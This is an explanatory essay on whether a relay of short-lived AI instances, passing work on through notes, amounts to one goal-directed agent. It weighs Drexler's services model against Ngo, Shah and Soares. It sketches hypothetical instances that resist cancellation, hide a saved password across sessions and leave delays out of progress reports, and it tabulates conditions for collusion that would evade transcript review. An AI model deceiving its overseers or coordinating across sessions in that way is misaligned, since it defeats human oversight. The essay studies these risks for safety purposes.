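# Whether a relay of short-lived AI instances amounts to one long-horizon agent

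## What a relay of AI instances is, and what it would mean to call it one agent

AI models now do jobs that take days or weeks, but a single run of a model often ends long before the job does. A language model works from its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once. The window has a fixed size and holds the model's instructions, the files it has opened and whatever it has written so far. When a job no longer fits, developers often stop the run and start a new one, which has no memory of the earlier work except what was left in files. Each run is called an instance, and a series of instances that work on one task in turn is called a relay, or chain.

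Whether a relay has goals of its own is a question for both philosophy and AI safety. Much writing on AI risk concerns systems that pursue distant goals, because such a system would have reasons to keep running and to gather resources. It is unclear how far this worry applies to a relay, in which each run may last an hour or less.

### Fifty sessions on an accounting system

Suppose a company wants to replace its old accounting software and has an AI model do the job in fifty one-hour sessions. An engineer writes a specification with fifty items, from importing the customer list to producing the year-end statements, and attaches tests that the new software must pass. The specification never changes. An ordinary program, called the harness, runs the sessions. It starts an instance of the model, gives it tools and access to the code, and prompts it to read the specification and the latest notes,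 do the next unfinished item, and write new notes. After an hour, the harness ends the session and starts another with a new instance.

The instance in session 17 has to build the sales-tax calculation. It remembers nothing of sessions 1 to 16. It learns from the notes that sixteen items pass their tests, and that amounts must be stored in whole cents because an earlier attempt with decimal fractions kept losing a cent. It builds the calculation, writes down that refunds across two tax years still look fragile, and stops. Session 18 starts from there. The handoff is the point where one instance stops and another takes over from notes, files or a summary. Anything the instance in session 17 worked out but didn't record in the notes or the code is lost.

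A relay can learn much less than a single agent would. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared two arrangements in artificial worlds whose rules the agents had to discover. In one, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one life each and inherited only a 300-character note. All six models tested learned less in the chain, which after eight lives had learned about as much as the single agent had after four. Three hundred characters is only a couple of sentences, and a software project could use longer notes, but length was only part of the problem. When the writer of the note could read the complete record, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the lost learning in the worlds where the loss was largest, even though the note was no longer.

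### Relays in practice

Real systems look much like the accounting example. A March 2026 engineering post on harness design from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an earlier harness in which one agent split a product specification into a task list. A coding agent then built the features one at a time and saved files to give the next session context.

Anthropic's more recent *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide for developers whose products include an agent that seems permanently present. The agent spends most of its time asleep. An event such as a scheduled task or a finished background job wakes it, and it does its work, saves information about what happened, and goes back to sleep. This cycle repeats indefinitely. The system around the model has an inbox for events, timers, a memory, permissions and an outbox. According to the guide, "always on" is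 "just a description of the user experience". The guide uses "agent" for the whole cycle and "run" for each stretch of work, which is convenient for engineering but doesn't establish where the goals are.

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) reports a larger relay. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can execute, and Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted one that could compile the Linux kernel. A short script ran Claude in an endless loop. Each pass started a new instance in a fresh container, with no context and with instructions to keep progress files up to date for the next instance. Sixteen of these loops ran in parallel. After nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, costing just under $20,000, they had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux for three families of processor. Carlini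 used no coordinating agent and imposed no process for managing high-level goals. In most cases an instance took up the "next most obvious" problem.

Members of a team who all work at once can ask each other questions, but an instance in a pure relay cannot ask its predecessor anything. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes an experiment with the first kind of team, in which one lead agent and 999 helpers took 28.7 hours to reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, sharing tasks and notes through a database. Carlini's project combined the two approaches by running several chains in parallel on the same code.

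How long an instance lasts is partly an engineering choice that changes as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early when it seemed close to its context limit, so Anthropic's harness cleared the window and started a fresh agent from a structured handoff. The next model tested, Opus 4.5, mostly didn't wrap up early, and the builds then ran as one continuous session. By April 2026, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* was calling the resets "dead weight". OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a single GPT-5.3-Codex run of about 25 hours, though that run also relied on files for the specification, plan and current status.

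The continuous sessions relied on compaction, in which a summary replaces the older parts of the conversation and the same run continues. Compaction makes it unclear where one instance ends and another begins, because a model that continues from a summary has lost much the same things as a successor that starts from notes. It would be odd if the number of agents in the accounting project depended on which technique the engineer picked, so anyone who counts a compacted run as one agent and a relay as fifty needs to explain why.

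Relays also differ in whether an instance can change what its successors aim at. In the accounting example, no instance can change the specification. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a project in which Claude could edit the plan as it worked, and later sessions followed the edited version.

### Lifetime and horizon

An instance's lifetime is how long it runs, which is one hour in the accounting example. Its horizon is how far into the future it aims to affect outcomes. The two can differ. The instance in session 17 may choose a slower way of storing tax records because auditors will need them next spring, months after its run has ended. People similarly plan beyond their own lifetimes when they write wills. By contrast, a program that monitors the temperature of a server room can run for years while responding only to the current reading.

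An instance can have a long horizon because of its specification alone. If it follows an instruction to write software the company can still maintain in ten years, it has a ten-year horizon for the hour it runs.

Engineers use "long-running" in different senses, which causes some confusion. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani (2026) separates three: reasoning over many dependent steps, a process that executes for hours or days, and an identity that outlives any single task. Osmani places the "time horizon" metric of the evaluation group METR under the reasoning sense. The metric estimates how long a task a model can complete with 50% reliability. Because it measures only what a model can get done, a model could score very high on it and still have no goals for anything after its run ends.

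### Goals, stances and incentives

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's choices can be explained by their tendency to bring about some outcome. It shows when the system meets an obstacle. If the tax tests fail and the instance tries one method after another, the outcome "the tests pass" explains what the attempts have in common. A script that issues the same command whatever happens shows no such pattern. The definition is a matter of degree because almost any behavior can be described after the fact as serving some goal. Even a rock can be described as optimizing for keeping its molecules together. Formal measures of goal-directedness therefore look at how much the supposed goal helps predict behavior.

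*The Intentional Stance* (1987), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, gives an influential account of when to attribute beliefs and desires to something. To take the intentional stance toward a system is to treat it as having beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. People who play against a chess computer do this when they ask what a player who wanted to win would do next, since tracing the program's calculations would take far too long. Dennett holds that if the stance predicts a system's behavior reliably and in detail, the system really does have beliefs, and there is no further fact to discover about whether it does. One can take the stance toward session 17, or toward all fifty sessions as if they were a single programmer who wants the new system to work, and it might predict well at both levels. Critics of Dennett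 answer that a goal requires an inner state that represents it and drives the behavior. In a relay, that state would have to be in the model, the specification or the notes.

Most long-term goals give whoever holds them reasons to keep existing, to keep the goal unaltered and to gain resources. These reasons are called convergent incentives. Steve Omohundro set out the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). For example, a system that wants a factory to run and a system that wants a forest to grow will both do better if nobody switches them off, even if neither values existence for its own sake.

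Such reasons are instrumental, meaning that they concern things that are useful for getting something else. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a very small instrumental goal by placing an agent in a grid where it had to fetch a key to get through a locked door. The agent succeeded every time. Money, computing power and continued operation help with far more goals than a key does, which is why Omohundro and Bostrom expected them to matter to systems with little else in common. The experiment also included keys that served no purpose, and such objects systematically influenced the agent's behavior too, so an agent may pick something up without having a plan for it.

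### Shah's planner and executor

*AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, contains an early sketch of a relay. Shah argues that even a very intelligent system need not pursue goals, although economic pressure might well lead people to build systems that do. One alternative is comprehensive AI services, Eric Drexler's model of general AI as many systems that do bounded tasks. Shah imagines a long-term planner whose training rewards good plans produced within an hour. An executor takes the plan, spends an hour on the next step, and leaves instructions for the steps after that.

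Shah infers that because each service is bounded and works in separate episodes, it no longer optimizes over the long term, though it could still be goal-directed. Short runs alone don't justify this inference, because a system that runs for an hour can still aim at results far in the future. The justification has to come from training. If training rewards a service only for results within its own episode, the service has no obvious reason to favor later results. Whether a model trained this way actually aims only at results within the episode is an empirical question.

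Shah then mentions that the same services can also be viewed as optimizing their total reward over all time instead of the reward in the current episode. In the accounting example, let *r*₁₇ be the reward that session 17 earns for its own item. On the episode view, the instance in session 17 chooses whatever makes *r*₁₇ large. On the aggregate view, it chooses whatever makes *r*₁₇ + *r*₁₈ + … + *r*₅₀ large, since it can't affect earlier rewards. The two views agree most of the time, but they differ if, say, a shortcut would pass the tax tests today and break the year-end statements in session 45. An instance that maximizes only its own reward takes the shortcut, while one that maximizes the total may leave its own item unfinished and repair the foundations.

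Cooperative behavior alone does not show which view is right, because an instance that pursues only *r*₁₇ would still help its successors if its harness rewarded careful notes. Shah wants to avoid the aggregate version because it tempts people to go back to thinking that a slightly wrong goal means big trouble.

### Three claims about the chain

An attribution is a claim that a goal or an incentive belongs to a particular unit, such as the instance or the chain. People discussing relays easily confuse two attributions and a third claim that attributes no goal to anything.

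1. The chain can finish long tasks.
2. The instances share a long-horizon goal.
3. The chain is itself one agent.

Carlini's compiler shows that chains of instances can finish long tasks. But finishing a task doesn't show that the chain has a goal of its own, just as an assembly line produces cars without wanting them. Much of the direction in Carlini's project came from outside the model. Most of the human effort went into the tests and feedback, because the instances would work on whatever problem the tests defined, even if it was the wrong one.

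If the instances share a long-horizon goal, then each of the fifty, during its hour, chooses partly so that the company will have sound books next year. This would mean that fifty agents agree, just as successive curators of a museum may all want the collection to survive. Agreement is easy to get in a relay because every instance runs the same model and reads the same specification. But success would not prove that the instances shared the goal, since the software could turn out well even if each instance cared only about passing the tests for its own item.

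The chain is one agent only if some outcome explains the choices of the whole series, including something that an account of each instance separately would miss. This could hold even if no instance planned beyond its own hour. Suppose session 22 breaks the invoices, session 23 sees a failing test and repairs them, and over fifty sessions the series keeps returning to the same target, whatever disrupts it. Observers will disagree about whether the chain is doing the steering or the engineer did it in advance by writing the tests.

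Whether the relay counts as an agent matters most for convergent incentives. For example, the company might consider canceling the project during session 31. If the instances are the only agents, and each cares only about its own item, the current instance has little reason to interfere beyond that item. Its run will end within the hour anyway, and a copied password would be useless to it afterwards. Short runs would then be an easy safety measure.

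If the instances share a long-horizon goal, the measure weakens. The current instance still has no stake in its own survival past the hour, but it has a reason to protect the project, and its successors can carry on what it begins. If the chain is one agent whose goal is the finished software, that agent would lose nineteen further sessions and the goal itself if the project were cancelled. Ending any one instance would not remove the agent's reasons to continue. It could act on those reasons through the notes, for example by saving a password in session 12 and suggesting in session 20 that progress reports leave out the delays. Someone who reviewed each session's transcript separately might see no reason in either to stop the work.

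## The case against: why a system of bounded services need not be an agent

Eric Drexler gave the most detailed argument against treating a group of AI systems as one agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). It appeared a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, so he did not have relays of language models in mind. He was responding to a common assumption in informal discussions of AI safety that a system made up of rational AI agents can, or even must, be modeled as a single agent. Drexler thinks the case for this is extraordinarily weak. He argues that neither intelligence nor rationality forces such a system to become an agent, though he doesn't claim that it can never be one.

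Drexler's alternative is comprehensive AI services, the model behind Shah's planner and executor. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report, Scott Alexander compares these services to specialized machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but people built the car, the crane and the gun separately. Together, Drexler's services could do everything a general AI could, including developing new services.

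### How little rationality requires

Drexler begins by granting that each service is a rational agent, in the sense that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the term in the 1940s. They considered an agent that chooses between gambles and whose preferences meet a few conditions. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C. They proved that every such agent acts as if it had a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to each outcome, and always chose the gamble with the highest expected utility. If a gamble leads to outcomes *o*₁, *o*₂, … with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, its expected utility is *p*₁*u*(*o*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*o*₂) + …

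An agent can meet the theorem's conditions without being a determined planner. An agent that never does anything meets them, and so does one that values all outcomes equally. An agent that acts only once also meets them, because it takes at least two choices to reveal an inconsistency. Drexler's main example is a predictive model that works as a fixed function, such as one that translates text. It could use superhuman knowledge of history and psychology to find the right word without needing a preference about anything that happens afterwards.

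The condition's weakness also limits what Drexler can conclude from it. A utility function that assigns 1 to exactly what the fifty accounting sessions did and 0 to every other history makes the chain count as maximizing utility, just as the rock counts as optimizing for keeping its molecules together. So when Drexler writes that systems of rational agents need not maximize any utility function at all, he can only mean functions that help predict behavior. Elsewhere in the chapter he is more careful and denies only that it is useful to regard competing services as one agent. That is a claim about prediction, and one has to check it for each system.

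### Tasks that end

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. Writers on AI risk usually cite it to warn that a highly intelligent system could have terrible goals. Drexler points out that such a system could equally well have no goal beyond a small task with a deadline. Convergent incentives come with goals of indefinite scope and duration. Google's translation system had no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and a larger data center the following year would not have helped it do that.

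A task is bounded in Drexler's sense if it has a narrow subject and limits on time, and if using resources counts against the system's performance. A narrow subject alone is not enough. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarking around 1990 that a machine whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess could pursue it by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery.

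A penalty on resource use limits how many resources a system should use to improve its result. Suppose it tries to maximize *Q* − *λC*, where *Q* is the quality of the result, *C* is the amount of resources it uses and *λ* is the penalty per unit. If quality can't exceed *Q*ₘ and the system can already reach *Q*₀ by ordinary means, no improvement can justify using more than (*Q*ₘ − *Q*₀)/*λ* extra units. Say the sales-tax item is worth up to 100 points, the instance can get 95 in a normal hour, and each dollar spent on computing subtracts a point. A scheme to obtain more computing power is then a waste if it costs more than five dollars. In Minsky's example *λ* is zero, so there is no such limit.

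Drexler concludes that strong optimization can make a system safer, because a better optimizer more reliably rejects wasteful plans. But this depends on whether the objective counts everything that matters. If it penalizes renting computers but not stealing them, plans that involve theft can score better. Drexler therefore wants the objective to penalize unintended effects on people as well as resource use.

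Someone has to keep a long project's distant goal in view, but in Drexler's sketch of automated engineering, the client does this, and the systems that do the work need not share the client's ten-year horizon. One system talks with the client and informally describes what the client wants, and another turns that description into a technical specification. A third generates, simulates and scores candidate designs, and good designs go into a shared library for later projects. People decide what to build, and no component has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. The accounting project has much the same shape, with the code and notes in place of the library. Drexler does expect that human organizations using AI services may eagerly pursue resources and self-preservation.

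Alexander was less sure that the workers would stay so limited. Intelligent creatures constantly decide what to look at, whose advice to seek and which part of a problem to try first, and in his Slate Star Codex review he asks whether high intelligence is possible without such choices. He also suggests that training in simulated worlds, which resembles evolution, might produce systems with agent-like drives before it produced bounded services. The first worry has held up well. Session 17 chooses which files to open and which explanation of a failed test to check, as coding agents now generally do. This makes it an agent for an hour, but doesn't show that the instance wants anything afterwards.

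### Adding up the utilities of several agents

Drexler argues that even if every service has a utility function, the group need not have one, because there is no canonical way to combine the individual functions. Suppose a coding system and a reviewing system disagree about whether to store the tax records in a compact or a readable format. The coder gives the compact format a utility of 1 and the readable format 0, while the reviewer gives them 0 and 0.6. If we add the numbers, the compact format wins by 1 to 0.6. But a utility function only represents an agent's choices, and the reviewer would make the same choices if we doubled all its numbers. The readable format would then win by 1.2 to 1. The two systems' preferences don't determine which scale is correct.

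Rational agents can also fail to get results that all of them would prefer. Suppose two instances run at the same time and share a test server. Cleaning up after itself takes an instance five minutes and saves the other fifteen, so if both clean up, each finishes ten minutes sooner than if neither does. But each saves five minutes by leaving its mess, whatever the other does, so if each cares only about its own time, neither cleans up. A single agent that wanted both jobs done quickly would clean up.

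Drexler considers this lack of harmony useful. A client may want one service to propose a plan and a rival service to criticize it. If the services are fixed functions, they can't negotiate or adapt to each other, so they can't collude.

Drexler then raises what he calls an even more fundamental objection. We can talk to one member of a group and not to that member's competitor. For example, the company could show the tax code to the reviewer and withhold the coder's explanation of it. Modeling the group as one entity assumes this option away, so the two models are structurally different. Drexler is right about that, but the structural difference alone doesn't rule out a common goal. An auditor can interview a firm's accountants one at a time even when the firm as a whole aims to make money.

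### Tropisms

Drexler expects a system of services to drift toward acquiring more resources and maintaining itself, even if no part of it intends this. He calls such a drift a tropism, the biological term for growth toward or away from something. A shoot on a windowsill bends toward the light because the cells on its shaded side lengthen faster, which requires no plan.

He goes through five goals that Bostrom lists as convergent and finds a tropism for each. The first is self-preservation. Most systems, though not missiles, avoid destroying themselves while they work, and people keep software that is useful and doesn't disrupt its own operation. The second is keeping one's goals intact. Software needs protection against tampering, which separate security services provide. These services let owners upgrade or replace the software, whereas an agent guarding its own goals would resist the upgrade.

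The next two are cognitive enhancement and better technology. AI research does make AI more intelligent overall, and competition keeps improving hardware and software, but Drexler finds that these large trends consist of many loosely connected research jobs, each with its own limits. The last is resources, which AI systems typically gain by providing services that people value, or by theft and fraud.

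The accounting relay could take part in such a drift. If it does well, the company may renew its budget and set up a similar relay for payroll, and other companies may copy the harness. After a few years there could be thousands of relays using far more computing power, even though no session had that as a goal.

All five goals are already at work in the global economy, which Drexler describes as a diffuse intelligent system. Speaking of the economy as having a will may be helpful, but it doesn't make the economy an agent. Drexler warns against defending the modest claim that a system tends to gain resources and then arguing as if this showed that it plans to. He also rejects the idea that a diffuse system would turn itself into a willful agent to pursue these goals better, because only something that already had a will could do so for that reason.

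The distinction affects what we should expect, because a tropism depends on local incentives. If relays spread because companies reward them with larger budgets, the spread should slow when the budgets stop growing, whereas an agent that wanted more relays would look for another way to get them. A tropism can still do great harm, just as fishing fleets can empty a sea even though no captain wants it empty.

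### Drexler's concessions

Drexler concedes that, since services can in principle be fully general, people could combine them to build complex agents, up to and including a unitary general AI. *decomposing agency capabilities without desires* considers four features that we generally expect an agent to have, and holds that there are possible agents in which separate components supply these features, connected by some kind of scaffolding. In a relay, the harness and the files would be the scaffolding.

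Agency could also arise without anyone intending it. Drexler notes that evolution produced powerful agents from lesser cognitive systems, and he concludes that the emergence of problematic agent behavior in AI is a real concern. He writes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, or between agents and non-agents. He warns that coupled services might develop risky agent-like behavior and recommends studying them with models of agents as well as ordinary engineering.

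People may also build dangerous agents on purpose. One of Drexler's examples is a reinforcement-learning system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. Such a system could bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid.

After these concessions, the 2019 argument shows only that we can't infer that a system is a rational agent from the fact that it consists of rational agents. It doesn't show that any particular system isn't an agent, and Drexler himself considers the line blurred. The word "coupled" in his warning matters for relays because the sessions of the accounting project are coupled through their notes and code much more tightly than a translation service is coupled to a theorem prover.

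### Open agencies and language models

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, from February 2023, made the argument more concrete by applying it to language models. It contrasts a unitary agent, which keeps its goals and plans inside one opaque system and acts on them itself, with an "open agency". In an open agency, people supply the goals as prompts, and models generate many plans, most of which go unused. Other models criticize and compare the plans, people use those assessments to choose, and task-focused agents carry out the steps with a schedule and a budget. Drexler argues that a goal-driven agent may defend its goal against change, whereas a planning model responds to whatever goal is in the prompt.

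Drexler notes that the roles in an open agency are easily mistaken for separate models, when one highly capable model could fill all of them. The only difference between two roles may then be their prompts, whereas a translation program and a theorem prover each lack the other's skills.

Drexler soon developed the proposal under the name role architectures. He recommended using language models for episodic tasks, each an independent trial that starts from the same fixed model. Even writing a long-term plan can be a short task of this kind. He accepted that some work needs files that persist between tasks, and that such files break the independence of the trials. To limit the risk, he suggested storing the information in a form that people can audit. The accounting notes are in plain English, which helps, but in the case of the saved password, an auditor could understand each note and still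 miss what sessions 12 and 20 were doing together.

A reader of Drexler's post objected that a system can be under pressures that none of its parts creates. The reader argued that even if all the agents were mostly aligned with human wishes, there would be immense pressure to get a larger budget. Another reader replied that the logs preserve any deceptive answer and that ten or twenty other systems would answer the same question, so a system that lied would risk exposure. This reply works well against a lie by a single component but less well against a slow drift that every component goes along with, and it assumes that the other systems are different enough to disagree.

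In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that we should expect AI systems to lack the drives of living things because they are selected differently. Evolution selects organisms that survive, while training selects model parameters that perform tasks well, and the system's own persistence is not part of the objective. Drexler also argues that useful memory doesn't require a lasting self. In fleet learning, for example, many copies of a system share what each has learned, so knowledge persists without any individual persisting.

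He allows for what he calls contingent agency, which results from particular conditions and design choices. Language models can show it because they learn from text written by people who want to survive and gain power, and a suitable context can bring those patterns out. It can also come from architectures that maintain a goal persistently, or from economic pressure on AI systems and companies.

Drexler's later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* accepts that systems which persistently pursue unbounded goals would favor resource acquisition and self-preservation. It argues that such pursuit depends on design and the structure of tasks, and that high capability alone doesn't produce it. Drexler describes the state of the art as "a pool of resources, not a creature". In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic found much of this sensible and took it as a reason to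 build institutions that can direct AI. If Drexler is right that dangerous agency depends on design, the design of a relay deserves as much attention as the length of its runs.

### Fifty copies of one model

Rationality is a weak condition for relays, as it is for anything else. But each instance in the accounting project makes hundreds of choices in an hour, runs tests and tries again when they fail, whereas the translation model acts once and stops. Drexler can accept this, since he allows that a single service can be an agent. It means only that the relay's safety can't depend on its parts being simple.

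Drexler's point about bounded tasks fits the accounting project quite well. The harness limits each run to an hour, and the project ends when fifty items pass their tests. An always-on agent is a harder case. Each of its runs might last ten minutes, but if it is told to keep the company's books in order, there is no last run. The cycle's task then has the indefinite duration that Drexler associates with convergent incentives. His argument would apply to each run but would not settle whether the whole cycle is an agent.

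The difficulty of adding up utilities largely disappears if the instances want the same thing. Suppose all fifty have the same utility function *u*, which depends only on the quality of the finished software. For any positive weights, *w*₁*u* + … + *w*₅₀*u* equals (*w*₁ + … + *w*₅₀)*u*, which ranks outcomes exactly as *u* does, so it no longer matters how we scale each instance's utilities. The difficulty returns if each instance cares only about its own item, because session 17 may then favor a shortcut that ruins session 45's work. We can't tell which case applies just from knowing that the instances run the same model. The instruction "finish your item" gives each instance a different goal, even though its wording is the same in every session.

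The structural difference between a group and a single agent also matters less in a relay. Only one session runs at a time, so the engineer can't play two members off against each other as they work. The engineer can intervene at a handoff, by editing the notes or by giving the next session to another company's model. But an engineer can do nearly the same with a single long run that relies on compaction, by editing the summary, so this kind of access does little to distinguish a relay from one long-running agent.

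Drexler's argument is strongest when the services are diverse, compete with each other and keep no memory. In a chapter on collusion, he asks when a set of AI systems could deceive the people who consult them, and he lists conditions that would make such deception easier or harder. He had question-answering systems in mind, but the conditions apply fairly easily to relays.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | The accounting relay |
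|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Fifty instances, all copies of one model |
| Partial cooperation is enough | One refusal ruins the plan | Varies with the plan, but no instance has the job of objecting |
| Similar actors with shared histories and objectives | Diverse actors, some with opposed objectives | Same model, same specification, same notes |
| Repeated decisions that all can observe | Single decisions that mostly stay hidden | Fifty rounds, and later instances can read earlier notes and code |
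| Common knowledge of the situation | Little common knowledge | Each instance can infer that its successors resemble it |

Most of the right-hand column is closer to the first column than to the second. The row on repeated decisions is a mixed case, because information flows only forward. Session 18 can build on what session 17 did but can't repay or punish it. Instances in a pure relay therefore can't exchange favors, which is how repeated dealings usually support cooperation. But instances that already share an objective don't need to do so. Session 12 can save the password simply because it expects later instances to pursue the same objective.

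Because the instances are alike, one of Drexler's replies is also weaker here. He considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems, though almost isolated from each other, infer that others like them exist and coordinate on that basis. He answers that such systems would also correctly infer the existence of others unlike them, including critics and competitors, and would see that conspiracy was risky. In the accounting relay, however, an instance would be right to infer that its successors were just like itself.

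The conditions in the table make a hidden plan easier to carry out, but they do not give the instances a reason to collude. That aim would have to come from elsewhere, such as training, the specification or something unusual in one session. A company whose model has no improper aims could run the relay for years without trouble. But Drexler's argument about collusion was attractive because it did not require trust in the components, and a relay of identical instances loses much of that advantage.

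Relays depart furthest from Drexler's design in their use of memory. He favors applying fixed systems to each problem with no record of earlier problems and only the information the current one requires. A relay needs a record of earlier work, because otherwise no session could continue it. Drexler can reply that notes preserve knowledge without preserving a self, as the note about storing amounts in whole cents does. But the next instance also learns from the note about refunds where to direct its effort, and the harness presents the same specification every hour. The goal therefore persists across handoffs, which looks a lot like the persistent goal maintenance that Drexler lists among the sources of contingent agency.

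An engineer could restore some of the protection by having another company's model review every handoff. The reviewer would have no memory of earlier reviews and would be told to look for anything the specification doesn't require. The engineer could also change what the training rewards in a note. Drexler observes that an adviser who gets credit for results has a reason to manipulate the client into following the advice, while an adviser judged only on how good the results would be if the client followed it does not. An instance that writes notes is advising its successor, so judging its notes this way would remove a motive for making them misleadingly persuasive.

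Cutting back the notes themselves does more harm, since chains with 300-character notes already learned less than single agents. A relay with no memory would come closest to Drexler's conditions, but session 17 would start the sales-tax calculation without knowing that decimal fractions lose a cent.

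## The case for: why a chain that finishes long tasks may act as one agent

Drexler's argument leaves open whether any particular system of services is an agent. Writers who expect such systems to behave like agents mostly reason from what long tasks require. Something has to keep the work directed at a distant result as circumstances change, and no single run in a relay lasts for the whole job.

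### Tasks that do not split

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the services model with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on CAIS* (2019). He found it plausible that services would replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built one system that could do everything. But he thought it would be harder to ensure that each service is safe by itself as services become more powerful, while weaker services would be harder to combine into something that competes with a unified agent.

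The second half of the dilemma depends on how well tasks divide. Ngo's example was his own essay. As he wrote, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading and kept changing. He couldn't see how one service would hold that impression and pass it to another that did the writing. Relays have this problem at every handoff. Session 17 may leave an accurate list of passing tests without conveying its sense that the invoice code is badly organized. It also has to guess what later sessions will need, which is hard without understanding the work they haven't started.

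Ngo accepted that a general AI could have parts. He objected to the requirement that people specify what each part does, or at least understand it, because systems that learned their own internal divisions were already beating hand-designed ones. Without that requirement, he argued, we could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways. Relays meet that requirement only in part, since an engineer writes the fifty items and can read the notes, but each session decides how to break up an hour of work.

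Ngo also expected services to merge. People use much the same mental abilities for most tasks, so if many services need the same abilities, one system that has them all will probably be more efficient. He was right about relays, where the same general model imports the customer list and calculates the sales tax. But sharing a model doesn't settle whether the chain is one agent, since the same model can answer fifty unrelated questions for fifty users without the answers forming an agent.

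### The overseer

In Drexler's design, people decide what to build and choose among plans. Ngo expects competition to push people out of these roles. When a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The AI services then consolidate into a system that makes decisions and acts on them, and its owners may give it an unbounded goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

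Something also has to allocate the services. Ngo thinks that combining them well on new tasks takes a broad understanding of the world, and that an overseer would probably need arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. If the overseer pursues its own goal, it can use the services to reach it, even if each service is bounded.

The accounting relay has no such overseer. But the company could replace the engineer with an AI manager that writes specifications, starts further relays for payroll and invoicing, and moves money between them. The manager might then have an open-ended goal, even though session 17 would do exactly what it did before. Someone who examined only the working sessions would miss that goal.

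Ngo guessed Drexler would reply that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. One service might draft a plan, another compare it with alternatives, and a third check progress every week. The two would then disagree about whether a divided overseer could compete with a unified one, which again depends on how well tasks divide. Carlini's compiler, built without a coordinating agent, is some evidence for Drexler's view. But a compiler can be tested on whether it translates programs correctly, and nobody can write a comparable test for whether a company should enter a new market.

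Another problem with Drexler's likely reply is that it works only if we already have some other reason to think that bounded runs don't add up to an agent. An overseer made of hourly sessions that read and update a plan file is itself a relay. If a relay can be one agent, dividing the overseer into short runs doesn't get rid of the agent.

Ngo's argument also has a gap concerning training. Shah, who described the planner and executor, pointed out that training an AI chief executive by ordinary trial and error would take many complete episodes of running a company, each lasting years. Developers would have to train on shorter stretches and hope that the system generalized, or use another method, which might not produce a goal-directed system. So a system can do a job that lasts years without having been trained on rewards for results years away. An overseer could still get a distant goal from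 its instructions, but whoever writes the instructions could then change that goal.

### The combined system of people and machines

Shah also examined an argument from economic efficiency. People have goals and build AI to help achieve them, so we might expect them to build AI that pursues goals. Shah thinks this argument supports expecting the person and the AI together to pursue the person's goals, but no single part of that system has to. For example, a person could decide each morning what an AI should do that day, and the AI could plan no further than the evening. Together they might carry out a ten-year project. Shah doesn't present this as safe, because very powerful optimization is probably unsafe even over one day.

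The accounting company is a combined system of this kind, so if the project succeeds, the company's directors and the engineer may have done most to guide it.

How much the relay has to steer itself depends on what people do. Shah notes that when an AI is much more intelligent than its user, the user will probably do best to delegate most or all decisions, and the AI may then look mostly goal-directed. Suppose the engineer reads the notes every evening for the first week, corrects two misunderstandings, and then stops reading. The sessions then have to catch such misunderstandings themselves. If they do, we have more reason than in the first week to attribute the goal to the chain, even though the model, the harness and the specification haven't changed.

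Companies also have a reason to tell a relay what result they want and leave the method open. Shah pointed out that goal-directed systems can find methods people haven't thought of, as the Go program AlphaGo did with its 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol. A relay that follows prescribed steps can't do this. Shah considered this a good argument for building goal-directed systems, but he also thought their dangers made it worth looking for alternatives.

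### Wanting as steering past obstacles

In 2023 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the stronger claim that being good at long tasks and having wants are more or less the same fact. He meant wanting in a behaviorist sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. We don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

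Soares reasons that the world is too large and surprising for anyone to plan every step toward a distant result in advance. A system pursuing such a result has to notice each obstacle, find a way around it and return to the same target. If each obstacle changed its target, it would rarely reach the original one. Success at long tasks therefore tends to come with the behavior that Soares calls wanting, which he treats as a matter of degree.

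The argument isn't limited to a single run. Suppose the bank changes the format of its statements in session 9, a software library turns out to have a bug in session 22, and the government changes a tax rate in session 38. Each time, the current session deals with the problem and later sessions keep working toward the same specification. No session meets all three problems, so only the behavior of the whole series shows a target that stays fixed through them. On Soares's definition, the series wants the finished software, even though its memory is in files.

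One commenter on Soares's essay similarly argued that a language model that only answers questions may have no worrying wants, but that combining it with a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out its answers may produce a system that does. Another commenter expected most real-world agency to come from the software that makes a model plan, criticize, act and repeat, and not from the model.

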